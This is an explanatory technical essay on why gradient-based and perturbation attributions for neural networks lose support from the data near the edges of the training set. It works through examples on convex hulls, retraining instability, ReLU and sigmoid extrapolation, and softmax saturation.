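# Why explanations of neural networks become unreliable near the edges of their training data

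## What an explanation of a network reports, and two ways it can be wrong

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training tunes those numbers until the outputs match a set of examples, such as past loan applications paired with a record of who defaulted. The trained network can score a new application, but it contains far too many numbers for a person to work out the reason for a score by inspecting them. Researchers have therefore developed methods that explain an output after the fact. Many of these methods give each input feature (an income figure, a pixel, the activity of a gene) a score, called an attribution, that measures how much the feature contributed to one output.

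Many attributions rest on the network's slope, the rate at which the output changes as a feature changes. Training examples fix the output at their own locations, but they fix the slope only indirectly, through the outputs of neighbouring examples. At the edge of the training data, those neighbours are missing on one side. An attribution for an input near that edge can therefore describe the network correctly even though the data did very little to determine the slope it is based on.

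### A function fitted to examples

The simplest useful network has two layers:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the list of input features, and the weights, in tables W₁ and W₂, and the biases b₁ and b₂ are adjustable numbers. Deeper networks repeat the same step (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, 2024). Each row of W₁ belongs to one unit, which forms a weighted sum of the features, adds its bias, and passes the result z through an activation function. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, uses the activation function max(0, z), so it outputs z when z is positive and the unit is on, and zero when z is negative and the unit is off.

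As long as the same units stay on and the rest stay off, each ReLU multiplies its input by either one or zero, so the network computes a linear function plus a constant. A region of input space where the on/off pattern stays the same is called a linear piece. At the border between two pieces, a unit switches on or off, and the slope jumps while the output stays continuous. The graph of a ReLU network therefore consists of flat facets joined at creases, and the weights and biases set the position and angle of each crease.

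Training by gradient descent starts from random weights. A single number, the loss, measures the mismatch between the network's outputs and the correct answers. The computer calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. A standard loss depends on the network's outputs at the training inputs, but not on its slope there or on its behavior at any other inputs. Because the starting weights and usually the order of the examples are random, two training runs on identical data end with different weights.

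### Four attributions for one function

The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the output with respect to each input feature, at one input. Training also uses derivatives, but with respect to the weights. In a linear model, the input gradient is the list of coefficients, as Nielsen, Dera and colleagues point out in *Robust Explainability* (2021), so it is a natural starting point for explaining a network.

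A feature's slope can differ greatly from its contribution to the output. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments, x₁ and x₂, whose total value in ten years is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar adds 10 dollars to the total if it goes into the second investment, but only 1.05 if it goes into the first. Yet an investor who put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second gets 105,000 from the first and only 10,000 from the second. Multiplying each partial derivative by the feature's value gives these contributions, and this attribution method is called gradient × input.

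In a network with creases, gradient × input can go badly wrong. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is gradient × input, although x is the only feature and accounts for the whole output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, replaces the gradient at one point with an average along a path:

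IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The baseline x′ is the reference input that the method compares x with. It is often all zeros, or a black image for an image classifier. As α goes from 0 to 1, the point where the gradient is evaluated moves in a straight line from x′ to x. The attributions always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. Software approximates the integral with a finite sum, typically of 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

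Perturbation methods change or remove features and record how the output responds, without using derivatives. Ancona and colleagues use the simplest version as a benchmark. It sets one feature to zero, runs the network again, and takes the drop in output as the feature's score. SHAP, a popular and more elaborate perturbation method, averages the effect of adding a feature over the possible orders of adding all the features.

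A network with a single ReLU unit, f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 3), is enough to compare the methods. Its output is 3 at the input (1, 4) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

At the input the unit is on, so the input gradient is (2, 1), and gradient × input is (2 × 1, 1 × 4) = (2, 4). For integrated gradients, the unit's sum at the point (α, 4α), a fraction α of the way along the path, is 6α − 3, so the unit is off for the first half of the path and on for the second. The average gradient is half of (2, 1), or (1, 0.5), and multiplying by the distances travelled, 1 and 4, gives (1, 2). Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 3 to 1, and setting x₂ to zero lowers it from 3 to 0.

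| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 2 | 1 | not meaningful |
| Gradient × input | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Removing one feature at a time | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The input gradient ranks x₁ first, while the other methods rank x₂ first. Only the integrated gradients attributions add up to the actual change in output. All the calculations are correct, but each method measures a different property of the same function.

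### Right about the network, unsupported by the data

An explanation is faithful to a network if it correctly describes the function the network computes. The input gradient is always faithful, because it is the exact derivative of that function. A reader can still draw an unfaithful conclusion from it, for instance that x plays no part in the flat example above because its gradient there is zero. Much of the literature on attribution concerns this kind of mistake. One of Sundararajan and colleagues' requirements is that two networks with equal outputs at all inputs must receive identical attributions, so that an attribution depends only on the function and not on how it is implemented. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restates this requirement in its taxonomy.

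Training compares a network's outputs with answers at only a finite list of points, so explanations need another standard. An explanation is supported by the data if it would still hold after retraining because the training data determines it.

The two standards come apart easily. Let network A be the function above, ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 3), and suppose that x₂ never exceeds 4 in the training data. Network B has one more unit:

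f_B(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 3) + 5 ReLU(x₂ − 4)

The extra unit outputs zero on every training example, so A and B agree on all of them and have the same loss. Gradient descent cannot remove the difference either, because the unit is off for every example and the derivatives of the loss with respect to its weights are therefore all zero. The weights stay where they are unless the training procedure also penalises large weights, in which case they shrink.

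At a new input just past the edge, (1, 4.01), network A outputs 3.01 and network B outputs 3.06, a difference few users would notice. The input gradient is (2, 1) for A and (2, 6) for B, so by this measure the most influential feature is x₁ in A and x₂ in B. Gradient × input for x₂ is 4.01 in A and 24.06 in B. Both gradients are faithful to their networks, but the data supports neither value for x₂, because both networks fit the training examples equally well.

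Integrated gradients does much better in this case, giving x₂ a score of about 2.01 in A and 2.06 in B, because completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in output and only a small part of the path lies beyond x₂ = 4. This protection weakens as the input moves further out, and a baseline unlike anything in the training data can introduce errors at the other end of the path.

The same manipulation is harder in the interior of the training data. If two examples lie next to each other along some line, their outputs fix the average slope between them, so any stretch steeper than that average must be offset by a shallower or opposite one before the next example. Past the last example, no offset is needed. The slope is similarly unconstrained in directions in which the data never varies, because training determines a classifier only along the data, as Anders, Pasliev and colleagues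 stress in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020).

Which standard matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know why a bank's deployed network rejected an applicant needs an explanation that is faithful to that network, even if its slope is arbitrary. Someone who wants to learn which genes affect a drug response, or to give an applicant advice that will still hold after the model's next update, needs an explanation that the data also support. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make a related distinction with similar examples in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, but they call an attribution "true to the data" if it respects correlations between features. They trained a linear model of five-year mortality without body mass index. One version of SHAP gave body mass index a score of zero, while another gave it credit because it correlates with features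 the model uses. Neither result shows whether a retrained model would yield the same scores.

### How much explanations change when networks are retrained

Networks A and B are invented examples, and real training runs might settle on similar slopes. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) studies this question in theory and in practice. It proves that, for any classifier with two labels and almost any second function, there is a new classifier that assigns the same label as the first at every input but has the gradient of the second function everywhere except in a thin band around the border between the labels. The proof builds this classifier by adding a constant to the second function where the label is positive and subtracting one where it is negative, which leaves the slope unchanged. The theorem requires only the labels to match, so networks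 that must also match numerical outputs at many nearby points have less freedom.

The experiments compared the input gradients of different networks at the same test inputs, using hundreds of networks for each of seven datasets. Networks trained on the same dataset differed only in their random seed or in a single omitted training example. The seizure dataset gives the clearest result. Accuracy was close to 98 per cent, and any two networks trained with different seeds gave different labels to at most 6 per cent of test inputs, but the rank correlation between their input gradients was only 0.32. The correlation between a single network's gradients at two unrelated inputs was 0.29, so changing the seed altered the explanation almost as much as changing the input. On the German Credit dataset, which has only 800 training examples, pairs of networks shared on average fewer than two of their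 five most important features. Gradients were more consistent on other datasets, with correlations of 0.75 for Taiwanese credit defaults and 0.83 for Adult.

*What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (Victor, 2026), a preprint on heat stress in corals, describes an extreme case with 13 samples and 90,579 features. The networks classified the samples well above chance, but the features with the largest gradients were no more consistent from seed to seed than features picked at random. Networks can evidently predict well even when the data do not determine which features have the largest gradients.

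Instability also depends on how detailed the explanation is. In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026), a study of networks that plan vehicle routes, gradients from four separately trained copies agreed on the most important stop about half the time. For one of the architectures, the same copies agreed on the dominant family of features in at least 95 per cent of cases.

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, report a starker figure for SHAP and integrated gradients on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced an explanation, and scored consistency as 100 per cent if the classifier did no better than guessing and 0 if it was always right. Consistency averaged about 33 per cent between networks that differed only in incidental training choices, such as the seed or the order of the data.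 The classifier can succeed by picking up a small but systematic difference between the explanations, so 33 per cent is not the share of features on which the networks agree.

Their comparison with support vector machines, an older kind of model, scored 94 per cent, which shows a weakness in retraining as a test. Fitting a support vector machine has a single best solution, so it gives almost the same slope whatever the seed, whether or not the data requires that slope. In a single-author preprint, *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) found that tree-based models fitted to the same data gave SHAP rankings in perfect agreement. Across the whole study, which also covered linear models and neural networks, 35.4 per cent of the pairs that agreed on predictions (measured by labels only) had a rank correlation below 0.5, and most of the disagreement was between different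 kinds of model. An attribution that changes on retraining lacks support from the data, but one that stays the same may do so because of the type of model.

These experiments show that training data often doesn't determine the slopes, but they don't show where, because none of them separates test inputs near the edge of the data from inputs in the middle. One clue is that explanations tend to become more stable as the training set grows, according to work reviewed in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026). But a large dataset can still hold only a handful of examples at the extremes of a feature. The remaining question is at which inputs, and in which directions, training data stops determining the slope that an explanation relies on.

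## Where the training data ends

Researchers define the edge of a training set in four main ways: by the range of each feature, the convex hull of the examples, the density of the examples, or the lower-dimensional surface on which many kinds of data lie. An input can be well inside the data by one definition and far outside it by another. The choice of definition matters for explanations because the data can determine a slope at an input only if there are examples on both sides of it, and some definitions are much better than others at identifying where this is true.

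### Four definitions of the edge

The training range of a feature is the interval between its smallest and largest value in the training data. Together, the ranges of all the features form a box, which chemists who build models to predict the properties of compounds call the bounding box. Checking whether an input lies in the box takes two comparisons per feature. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* (Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues, 2012) points out that the box does not account for correlations between features or for empty regions inside it.

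The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains every training example. In two dimensions it is the outline of a rubber band stretched around the points. An input x lies in the hull of the examples x₁, …, xₙ if it is a weighted average of them:

x = α₁x₁ + … + αₙxₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0 and α₁ + … + αₙ = 1

The hull fits inside the box and leaves out its empty corners, but it still includes any gap in the middle of the data. Many authors call prediction inside the hull interpolation and prediction outside it extrapolation.

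Extrapolation can also mean prediction outside the support, the set of inputs that the training distribution can produce. The support depends on the distribution rather than the sample, so it can include incomes higher than any found among 1,000 loan applicants. It is often too large to be useful. A normal distribution, for example, has some density everywhere, so its support has no edge. In practice, people use the region where the density exceeds a chosen threshold, such as the smallest region that holds 95 per cent of the distribution. This region can have holes and inward curves, but finding it requires estimating the density, which is hard with many features.

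The data manifold is a lower-dimensional surface in the input space that the data lies on or near. For example, random pixel values almost never form a recognisable photograph, and real photographs differ from one another in far fewer ways, such as lighting, pose and position, than they have pixels. An input can fall outside the training data by lying on this surface but beyond the last examples, or by lying off the surface in a direction in which the training data never varies.

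### Two inputs at the same distance from the centre

Suppose a training set has two features, each standardised to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The examples form a long, thin cloud along the diagonal. The inputs (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) are both 2.12 units from the centre in straight-line distance. Both lie within the range of each feature, since about 7 per cent of normally distributed values exceed 1.5.

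The Mahalanobis distance takes the shape of the cloud into account:

D(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

Here μ is the mean of the training data and Σ is the covariance matrix, the table of the features' variances and covariances. With a single feature the formula reduces to the number of standard deviations from the mean. In this example Σ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.95 elsewhere, so its determinant is 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975, and for an input (a, b) the formula becomes

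D² = (a² − 1.9ab + b²) / 0.0975

For (1.5, 1.5) this gives (2.25 − 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975 = 2.31, so D is about 1.5. For (1.5, −1.5) the middle term changes sign, which gives (2.25 + 4.275 + 2.25) / 0.0975 = 90, so D is about 9.5. If the data is normally distributed, about 32 per cent of examples have a larger D than (1.5, 1.5), and about 3 in 10²⁰ have a larger D than (1.5, −1.5).

The two results differ because the cloud is wider along the diagonal, where its standard deviation is √1.95, or 1.40, than across it, where the standard deviation is √0.05, or 0.22. As the correlation approaches 1, the width across the diagonal shrinks to zero. When the correlation equals 1, the cloud is a line, which is a one-dimensional data manifold. Σ then has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

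The definitions also give different results on real data with only a few features. Sahigara and colleagues tested them on a neural network trained on 378 compounds, using five features, to predict how strongly a chemical accumulates in living organisms. Of 95 test compounds similar to the training set, none fell outside the box, 6 fell outside a Mahalanobis threshold, 22 outside the convex hull and 29 outside the dense region. For 108 compounds from another source, the counts were 2, 5, 31 and 46. The Mahalanobis and density counts depend on the thresholds the study chose. In both sets, predictions were less accurate outside the dense region than inside it. Predictions were also less accurate outside the hull in the second set, but in the first set errors were slightly smaller outside the hull than inside.

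### Edges in many dimensions

With many features, most inputs are close to some edge. Consider data spread uniformly over a cube with sides of length 1, and count a point as near the edge if it lies within 0.05 of any face. The points that are not near the edge fill a smaller cube with sides of length 0.9. In d dimensions the inner cube has volume 0.9ᵈ, so the share of points near the edge is 1 − 0.9ᵈ:

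| Number of features | Share of points near the edge |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

Real data is rarely uniform, and correlated features behave like a smaller number of independent ones. Even so, many points in real datasets are extreme in at least one variable, according to *Introduction to Local Methods for Regression and Classification*, university course notes.

A new input with many features often falls outside the range of the training data on at least one of them. With 1,000 training examples, a new value of a continuous feature is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 1,001st, so the probability that it sets a new minimum or maximum is 2/1,001. With 500 independent features, the chance that at least one value is out of range is 1 − (1 − 2/1,001)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

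The convex hull starts to exclude new points much sooner. When there are fewer examples than features, the hull is flat in some directions, and a new point almost never lies in it. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) calls the hull "ultimately useless" in this situation. In the coral study described earlier, the hull of the 13 samples has at most 12 dimensions, which leaves at least 90,567 in which the samples do not vary. *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (2024) reserves the word hyperpolation for predictions at points outside even the affine hull, which is the smallest flat space (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that contains the data.

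### The dispute over the convex hull

Having more examples than features does not help much. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argued that in any dataset with more than about 100 dimensions, new points almost never fall in the convex hull of the training data. They start from a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of N others tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if it is below. The theorem holds only in the limit, but as a rough guide, the threshold for 100 dimensions is about 11 trillion examples.

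Simulations by Balestriero and colleagues showed that new points still fall outside the convex hull of the training data when the data lies on a low-dimensional manifold, such as a curve that bends through many dimensions. How often this happens depends on the dimension of the affine hull, the smallest flat space that contains the data. The same pattern appeared inside a trained image classifier, which represents each image by 512 numbers. When the researchers picked 10 of these numbers at random, 90 per cent of the test images from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, lay in the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30.

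Image classifiers are accurate on these test images, so Balestriero and colleagues concluded that hull membership is a poor guide to whether a prediction is good, and called for better definitions. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, had already found that every test image lies outside the hull in two standard datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The distances were moderate, with the most remote CIFAR-10 test image about 3,500 units from a hull 13,621 units in diameter. Random images would lie much further away.

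Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, objected that the result depends on the coordinates. For example, if two training points lie on a circle at 0 and 90 degrees, a new point on the circle at 45 degrees is between them when position is measured by angle, but in the plane it is off the straight line that joins them, and so outside their hull. Bonnasse-Gahot trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and used a second network to compress the 128 numbers in their last hidden layer. Between four and eight numbers were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy, and in this compressed space almost all test images lay inside the hull.

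Compression can also create the appearance of interpolation. Every point in the hull is a weighted average of training points, and a linear projection preserves weighted averages, so discarding dimensions can move points into the hull but never out of it. Bonnasse-Gahot's compression was nonlinear, and the preserved accuracy is some evidence that it kept the relevant structure. Yousefzadeh, however, found all CIFAR-10 test images outside the hull even in the 64-dimensional layer just before a network's final classification step, and found no sign of a manifold on which the network interpolates. The two findings are compatible because Yousefzadeh's concerns the layer's own coordinates and Bonnasse-Gahot's concerns a curved surface within them. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) judges that both accounts are probably right, and that most predictions are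 close to interpolation on the manifold but extrapolation relative to the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot's other experiment is more useful for locating the edge. It used a 16-dimensional compressed space in which about half the test images lay inside the hull, so hull membership could be compared with distance to the nearest training example. Distance better predicted whether the network classified an image correctly. The network was more likely to misclassify images inside the hull that were far from any training example, and it was usually right about images just outside the hull if they were close to one.

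*Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials* (Zeni, Anelli and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion for linear models, rather than neural networks, that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on them. Every test point lay in the hull when the atoms were described with only two numbers, but almost none did with the 10 to 20 numbers that the models needed to reach their best accuracy. Errors on forces grew as the density of training examples around the test point fell, though the exact relationship varied with the material and the description. Hull membership gave no information about the size of the error.

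A model can also predict well where training data is sparse. *Into the danger zone* (2026) identifies classes of very smooth functions that a model can learn accurately even well beyond the training distribution, within a region whose size depends on how smooth the function is. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) constructed a case where distance-based measures gave the highest uncertainty to queries whose answers the correct rule already determines.

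These experiments measured the accuracy of predictions, and an accurate prediction is easier to get than an accurate slope. Networks A and B from the earlier example had almost the same output just past the edge of their data, but very different slopes. Nearby training examples therefore justify more confidence in a prediction than in an attribution based on its slope. The examples can determine the slope in a given direction only if they differ from one another in that direction.

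### Gaps, rare categories and saturated pixels

Three kinds of input show how far the definitions diverge.

| Input | Feature ranges | Convex hull | Dense region | Data manifold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient of 45, when all training patients are under 30 or over 60 | Inside | Usually inside if there are few features | Outside | Near it, in an empty stretch |
| An applicant in a category with three training examples | Inside | Usually outside | Barely covered | Depends on the other features |
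| A handwritten digit with some pixels at full brightness | On the boundary | Usually outside | Can be well covered | Near it |

The Mahalanobis distance, like the box and the hull, fails to detect the gap between 30 and 60. If the two age groups are equally large and centred on 25 and 65, the mean age is 45, so a patient of 45 has a distance of zero for age despite resembling nobody in the training data. The formula works badly when the data form two clouds rather than a single elliptical one. The distance to the nearest training examples does detect the gap. For slopes, a gap in the middle is less harmful than an outer edge but is still a problem. If the predicted risk is 0.1 at age 30 and 0.4 at age 60, the slope in between must average 0.01 per year. However, a network could fit both groups perfectly while its predicted risk stays flat across the gap except for a rise of 0.15 per year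 between 44 and 46.

Rare categories are a problem because of how models encode them. The usual method, described in the textbook chapter *Overview of Supervised Learning*, gives each category its own feature, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that 3 of 10,000 loan applicants are commercial divers. A fourth diver is within the diver feature's range of 0 to 1. But the new applicant is in the hull only if they are a weighted average of the three existing divers alone, because any weight on other applicants would make the diver feature less than 1. With more than two other features, a fourth diver will almost certainly be outside the hull.

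The three divers are also the only examples that train the network's response to the feature. In the first layer, the derivative of the loss with respect to a weight is proportional to the value of the feature that the weight multiplies, which is zero for the other 9,997 applicants. The weights on the diver feature therefore depend on three examples and on their random starting values, and so does any attribution computed from them. If every feature is a 0 or a 1, the hull can't show whether a new input resembles the training data. Each possible input is a corner of a cube, and Balestriero and colleagues note that every corner lies outside the hull of the others, so a new combination of answers is always outside, however many similar ones the training data contains.

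Saturated pixels present the opposite problem, because an input can be at the end of a range without being unusual. Pixel values typically run from 0 to 255, and images of handwritten digits contain many pixels at or near both ends. Such an image lies on the boundary of the box in hundreds of dimensions, yet thousands of training images may share the same values. The training examples lie on only one side of that boundary, so they can show what happens when a white pixel gets darker but not what happens above 255, where the network still computes an output although no image can exist.

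### Limits of the data and limits of the variable

A feature's training range can end because the sample contains no values beyond it or because the variable cannot take them. If the highest income in a bank's training data is 400,000 dollars, an applicant with 500,000 may still apply, and the network will have to score that application with a slope that the data does little to determine. By contrast, if tax-deductible spending is capped at 100 per cent of income, no applicant will have a value of 110 per cent, and no 8-bit image will contain a pixel value of 256. How the network behaves beyond such a limit has no effect on its predictions in use, but it can affect an explanation if the method evaluates the network there or the user reads the slope as advice to increase a feature that is already at its maximum.

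Some limits come from the measuring instrument. In an overexposed photograph, a pixel value of 255 means "at least this bright", so scenes of very different brightness receive the same value. The same happens in surveys that record every income above some level as that level. The data then has many examples at the feature's maximum, but does not show how the true values differ above it.

Combinations of features have limits too. An age of 25 and 40 years of work are each ordinary values, but nobody can have both. In the correlated example, the empty corner around (1.5, −1.5) could be impossible in the same way, or it could hold real cases that the sample missed. The training data would be the same either way, so telling the two apart takes knowledge of the subject.

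## How networks behave beyond their training data

A trained network returns an output for any input, however far it lies from the training data. Networks A and B in the earlier example show that a ReLU network can in principle behave in almost any way past its last training example, but trained networks are more regular. Their behaviour depends mainly on the activation function, on whether a later step limits the size of the output, and on how the input differs from the training data. Each pattern of behaviour produces a characteristic gradient, which often depends more on the network's design than on the relationship in the data.

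### Why the last linear piece never ends

Inputs that move away from the origin in a fixed direction v can be written as tv, where t is the distance. The sum inside a first-layer unit is then t(w·v) + b, where w is the unit's list of weights and b is its bias. This sum is a straight line in t, so it crosses zero at most once, and the unit switches on or off at most once. After the last of these switches, every first-layer output is either zero or a straight line in t. The second-layer sums are then straight lines too, so each crosses zero at most once more, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Because the network has finitely many units, the switching stops at some distance. Beyond that distance, the output is a straight line in t, and its partial derivatives are constant.

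In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that a straight line through the input space eventually enters a region where the network is linear and stays there to infinity. Each linear region is convex, so a line that leaves one can never return, and there are only finitely many regions. The proof also covers networks with convolutional layers, skip connections and max pooling, because these all keep the function piecewise linear.

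This argument does not show where the last piece begins, and in theory there could be thousands of creases between the data and that piece. In practice, little would put them there, because training moves creases to reduce errors on the examples and, as Rocha and colleagues point out, there are no examples outside the data to cause new ones to form.

### How soon a network becomes linear

A theorem by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, describes how quickly the slope settles. For any direction v and any step h > 0,

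[f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h → β_v as t → ∞

The constant β_v depends on the training data and on the direction. The gap between the slope and β_v shrinks as O(1/t), where t is the distance along that direction. The theorem assumes a two-layer ReLU network trained with squared-error loss in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this idealised setting, the network is infinitely wide, its random starting weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitely small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method that predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples.

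Counting creases suggests a rough explanation for the rate. In this regime individual weights barely move during training, so the creases stay roughly where they started. If a unit's bias and its weight along v are both standard normal random numbers, the distance to its crease is the ratio of the two, and the share of units with a crease beyond distance t is about 1/(πt). That share is 3 per cent at t = 10 and 0.3 per cent at t = 100, so fewer units remain to bend the line as t grows.

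Xu and colleagues also trained ordinary finite networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes. They fitted straight lines to the predictions outside the training range, and R², the share of the variance that a line accounts for, was always above 0.99. An R² this high does not establish that the slope is constant. A straight line fitted to x² between 3 and 6 has an R² of 0.993, although the slope doubles from 6 to 12 over that interval. The plots are better evidence of a constant slope, because they show the predictions straightening out close to the edge of the data.

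The theorem concerns the slope along v, which is a weighted sum of the partial derivatives. Far from the origin, the gradient × input attributions therefore add up to roughly tβ_v, but the theorem does not determine how that total is divided among the features.

Later work has extended the 2020 result and found its limits. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved that for infinitely wide ReLU networks of any depth, some training sets make the output, averaged over random starting weights, grow without limit. *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025), a theoretical preprint, reversed the setting by placing all the training data very far from the origin and evaluating the network near the origin. There the network extrapolates as a quadratic, because the kernel depends on where the origin lies.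 Extrapolation can therefore change with how a feature is coded, for instance if a date is entered as 2020 instead of as years since the study began.

### One parabola, three activation functions

Rocha and colleagues compared three activation functions on the same task. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 64 units to reproduce f(x) = x² from examples between −3 and 3, then evaluated them between −6 and 6. One network used ReLU. Another used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The last used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers, the architecture behind large language models. All three fitted the examples almost exactly, but they imply very different explanations at x = 6:

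| Function | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| True function, x² | 12 | 72 |
| ReLU network | about 6 | about 36 |
| Sigmoid network, on its plateau | about 0 | about 0 |
| GELU network, on its right tail | 5.5 | 33 |

Beyond the edge of its training data, the ReLU network roughly follows the tangent at that edge, 6x − 9. At x = 6 it outputs about 27 instead of 36, which is 25 per cent too low, and its gradient is about 6 instead of 12, which is 50 per cent too low.

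The sigmoid network's output keeps rising past 9, the true value at the edge, and levels off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The two heights differ even though the parabola is symmetrical, because different units remain active at each end. The gradient is close to zero on both plateaus, which suggests that x has no influence where the true function is steepest.

GELU behaves less predictably. The function is zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A single unit grows in a straight line when z is large and positive, and flattens out at zero when z is large and negative. A network trained to fit a parabola usually diverges on both sides, because it needs both units with positive input weights, which grow on the right, and units with negative input weights, which grow on the left. In the trained network, 34 units had positive input weights and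 produced a slope of 5.50 on the far right, while the other 30 produced a slope of −5.93 on the far left. Of 15 networks with 4 to 128 units, 14 diverged on both sides. The other had only positive input weights, so it flattened out on the left.

The GELU slopes describe the network far from the data, where Rocha and colleagues checked them at x = ±200. At x = 6 the GELU network may still be bending towards its tail, and up to that point it followed the parabola more closely than the other two networks did. Its gradient at x = 6 could therefore be above 5.5. The sigmoid network may also not have flattened completely by that point.

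Retraining with the same activation function might not expose these errors. Ziomek and colleagues trained ReLU networks on a sine wave, a straight line and a parabola, with five random seeds for each. The networks extended the trend near the edge of the data in a straight line, whatever the seed. Retraining a ReLU network on the parabola could therefore give a gradient of about 6 beyond the data every time, while switching to a sigmoid could give a gradient of zero, even though the data supports neither value.

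*A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) shows the same contrast in networks that predict how far soil settles under a load. Settlement slows over time and approaches a final value. ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks (tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1) all fitted the first two years with a typical error of 2 to 3 millimetres. When they extrapolated to ten years, the ReLU network predicted that the soil would keep settling at a constant rate, and the other two levelled off too early. An engineer who read the gradient with respect to time would conclude from the ReLU network that the ground was still sinking steadily, and from the others that it had stopped.

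### Saturation

For networks with one input and sigmoid or tanh units, levelling off is unavoidable. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that beyond the upper end b of the training range, the output approaches a constant f∞ exponentially fast:

|f(x) − f∞| ≤ C e^(−κ(x − b))

The positive constants C and κ depend on the trained weights, so the plateau can begin well past the edge. In the parabola experiment, the sigmoid network's output more than doubled after x = 3 before it levelled off.

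The gradient vanishes because the slope of the sigmoid falls quickly, from 0.25 at z = 0 to 0.0066 at z = 5 and 0.00005 at z = 10. The chain rule multiplies the slopes of successive layers, so one fully saturated layer brings the whole gradient close to zero. The same failure occurred in the earlier example of 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where the only feature received a score of zero.

Integrated gradients does better here. With a single feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. If the baseline is 0, where the output is also about 0, the attribution to x is 20 to 23 on the sigmoid plateau and about 27 for the ReLU network at x = 6, compared with a correct value of 36. These scores include the error in the network's output but not the larger error in its slope.

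### Confident classifiers and vanishing gradients

A classifier usually computes a score for each class, f₁, …, f_K, and converts the scores into probabilities with a step called softmax:

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K))

Softmax keeps the probabilities between 0 and 1, but it does not limit the class scores. Along any direction in a ReLU network, each score eventually changes linearly with distance, and the class whose score has the greatest slope leads by a growing margin. Hein and colleagues proved that, for almost every direction, the probability of one class therefore tends to 1. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical gradients within a linear region. For example, if two classes start with equal scores and the difference grows by one unit per unit of distance, the probability of the higher-scoring class is 73 per cent at a distance of 1 and 99.3 per cent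 at a distance of 5.

The effect on an explanation depends on whether it differentiates the class score or the probability. The gradient of a class score stays constant on the last linear piece. With two classes, the gradient of the probability p equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the scores, and at p = 0.999 this factor is about 0.001. It multiplies all features' attributions equally, so their ranking stays the same but their absolute values become very small. For the same prediction, a tool that explains the score can therefore give a feature a large attribution while a tool that explains the probability gives it a negligible one.

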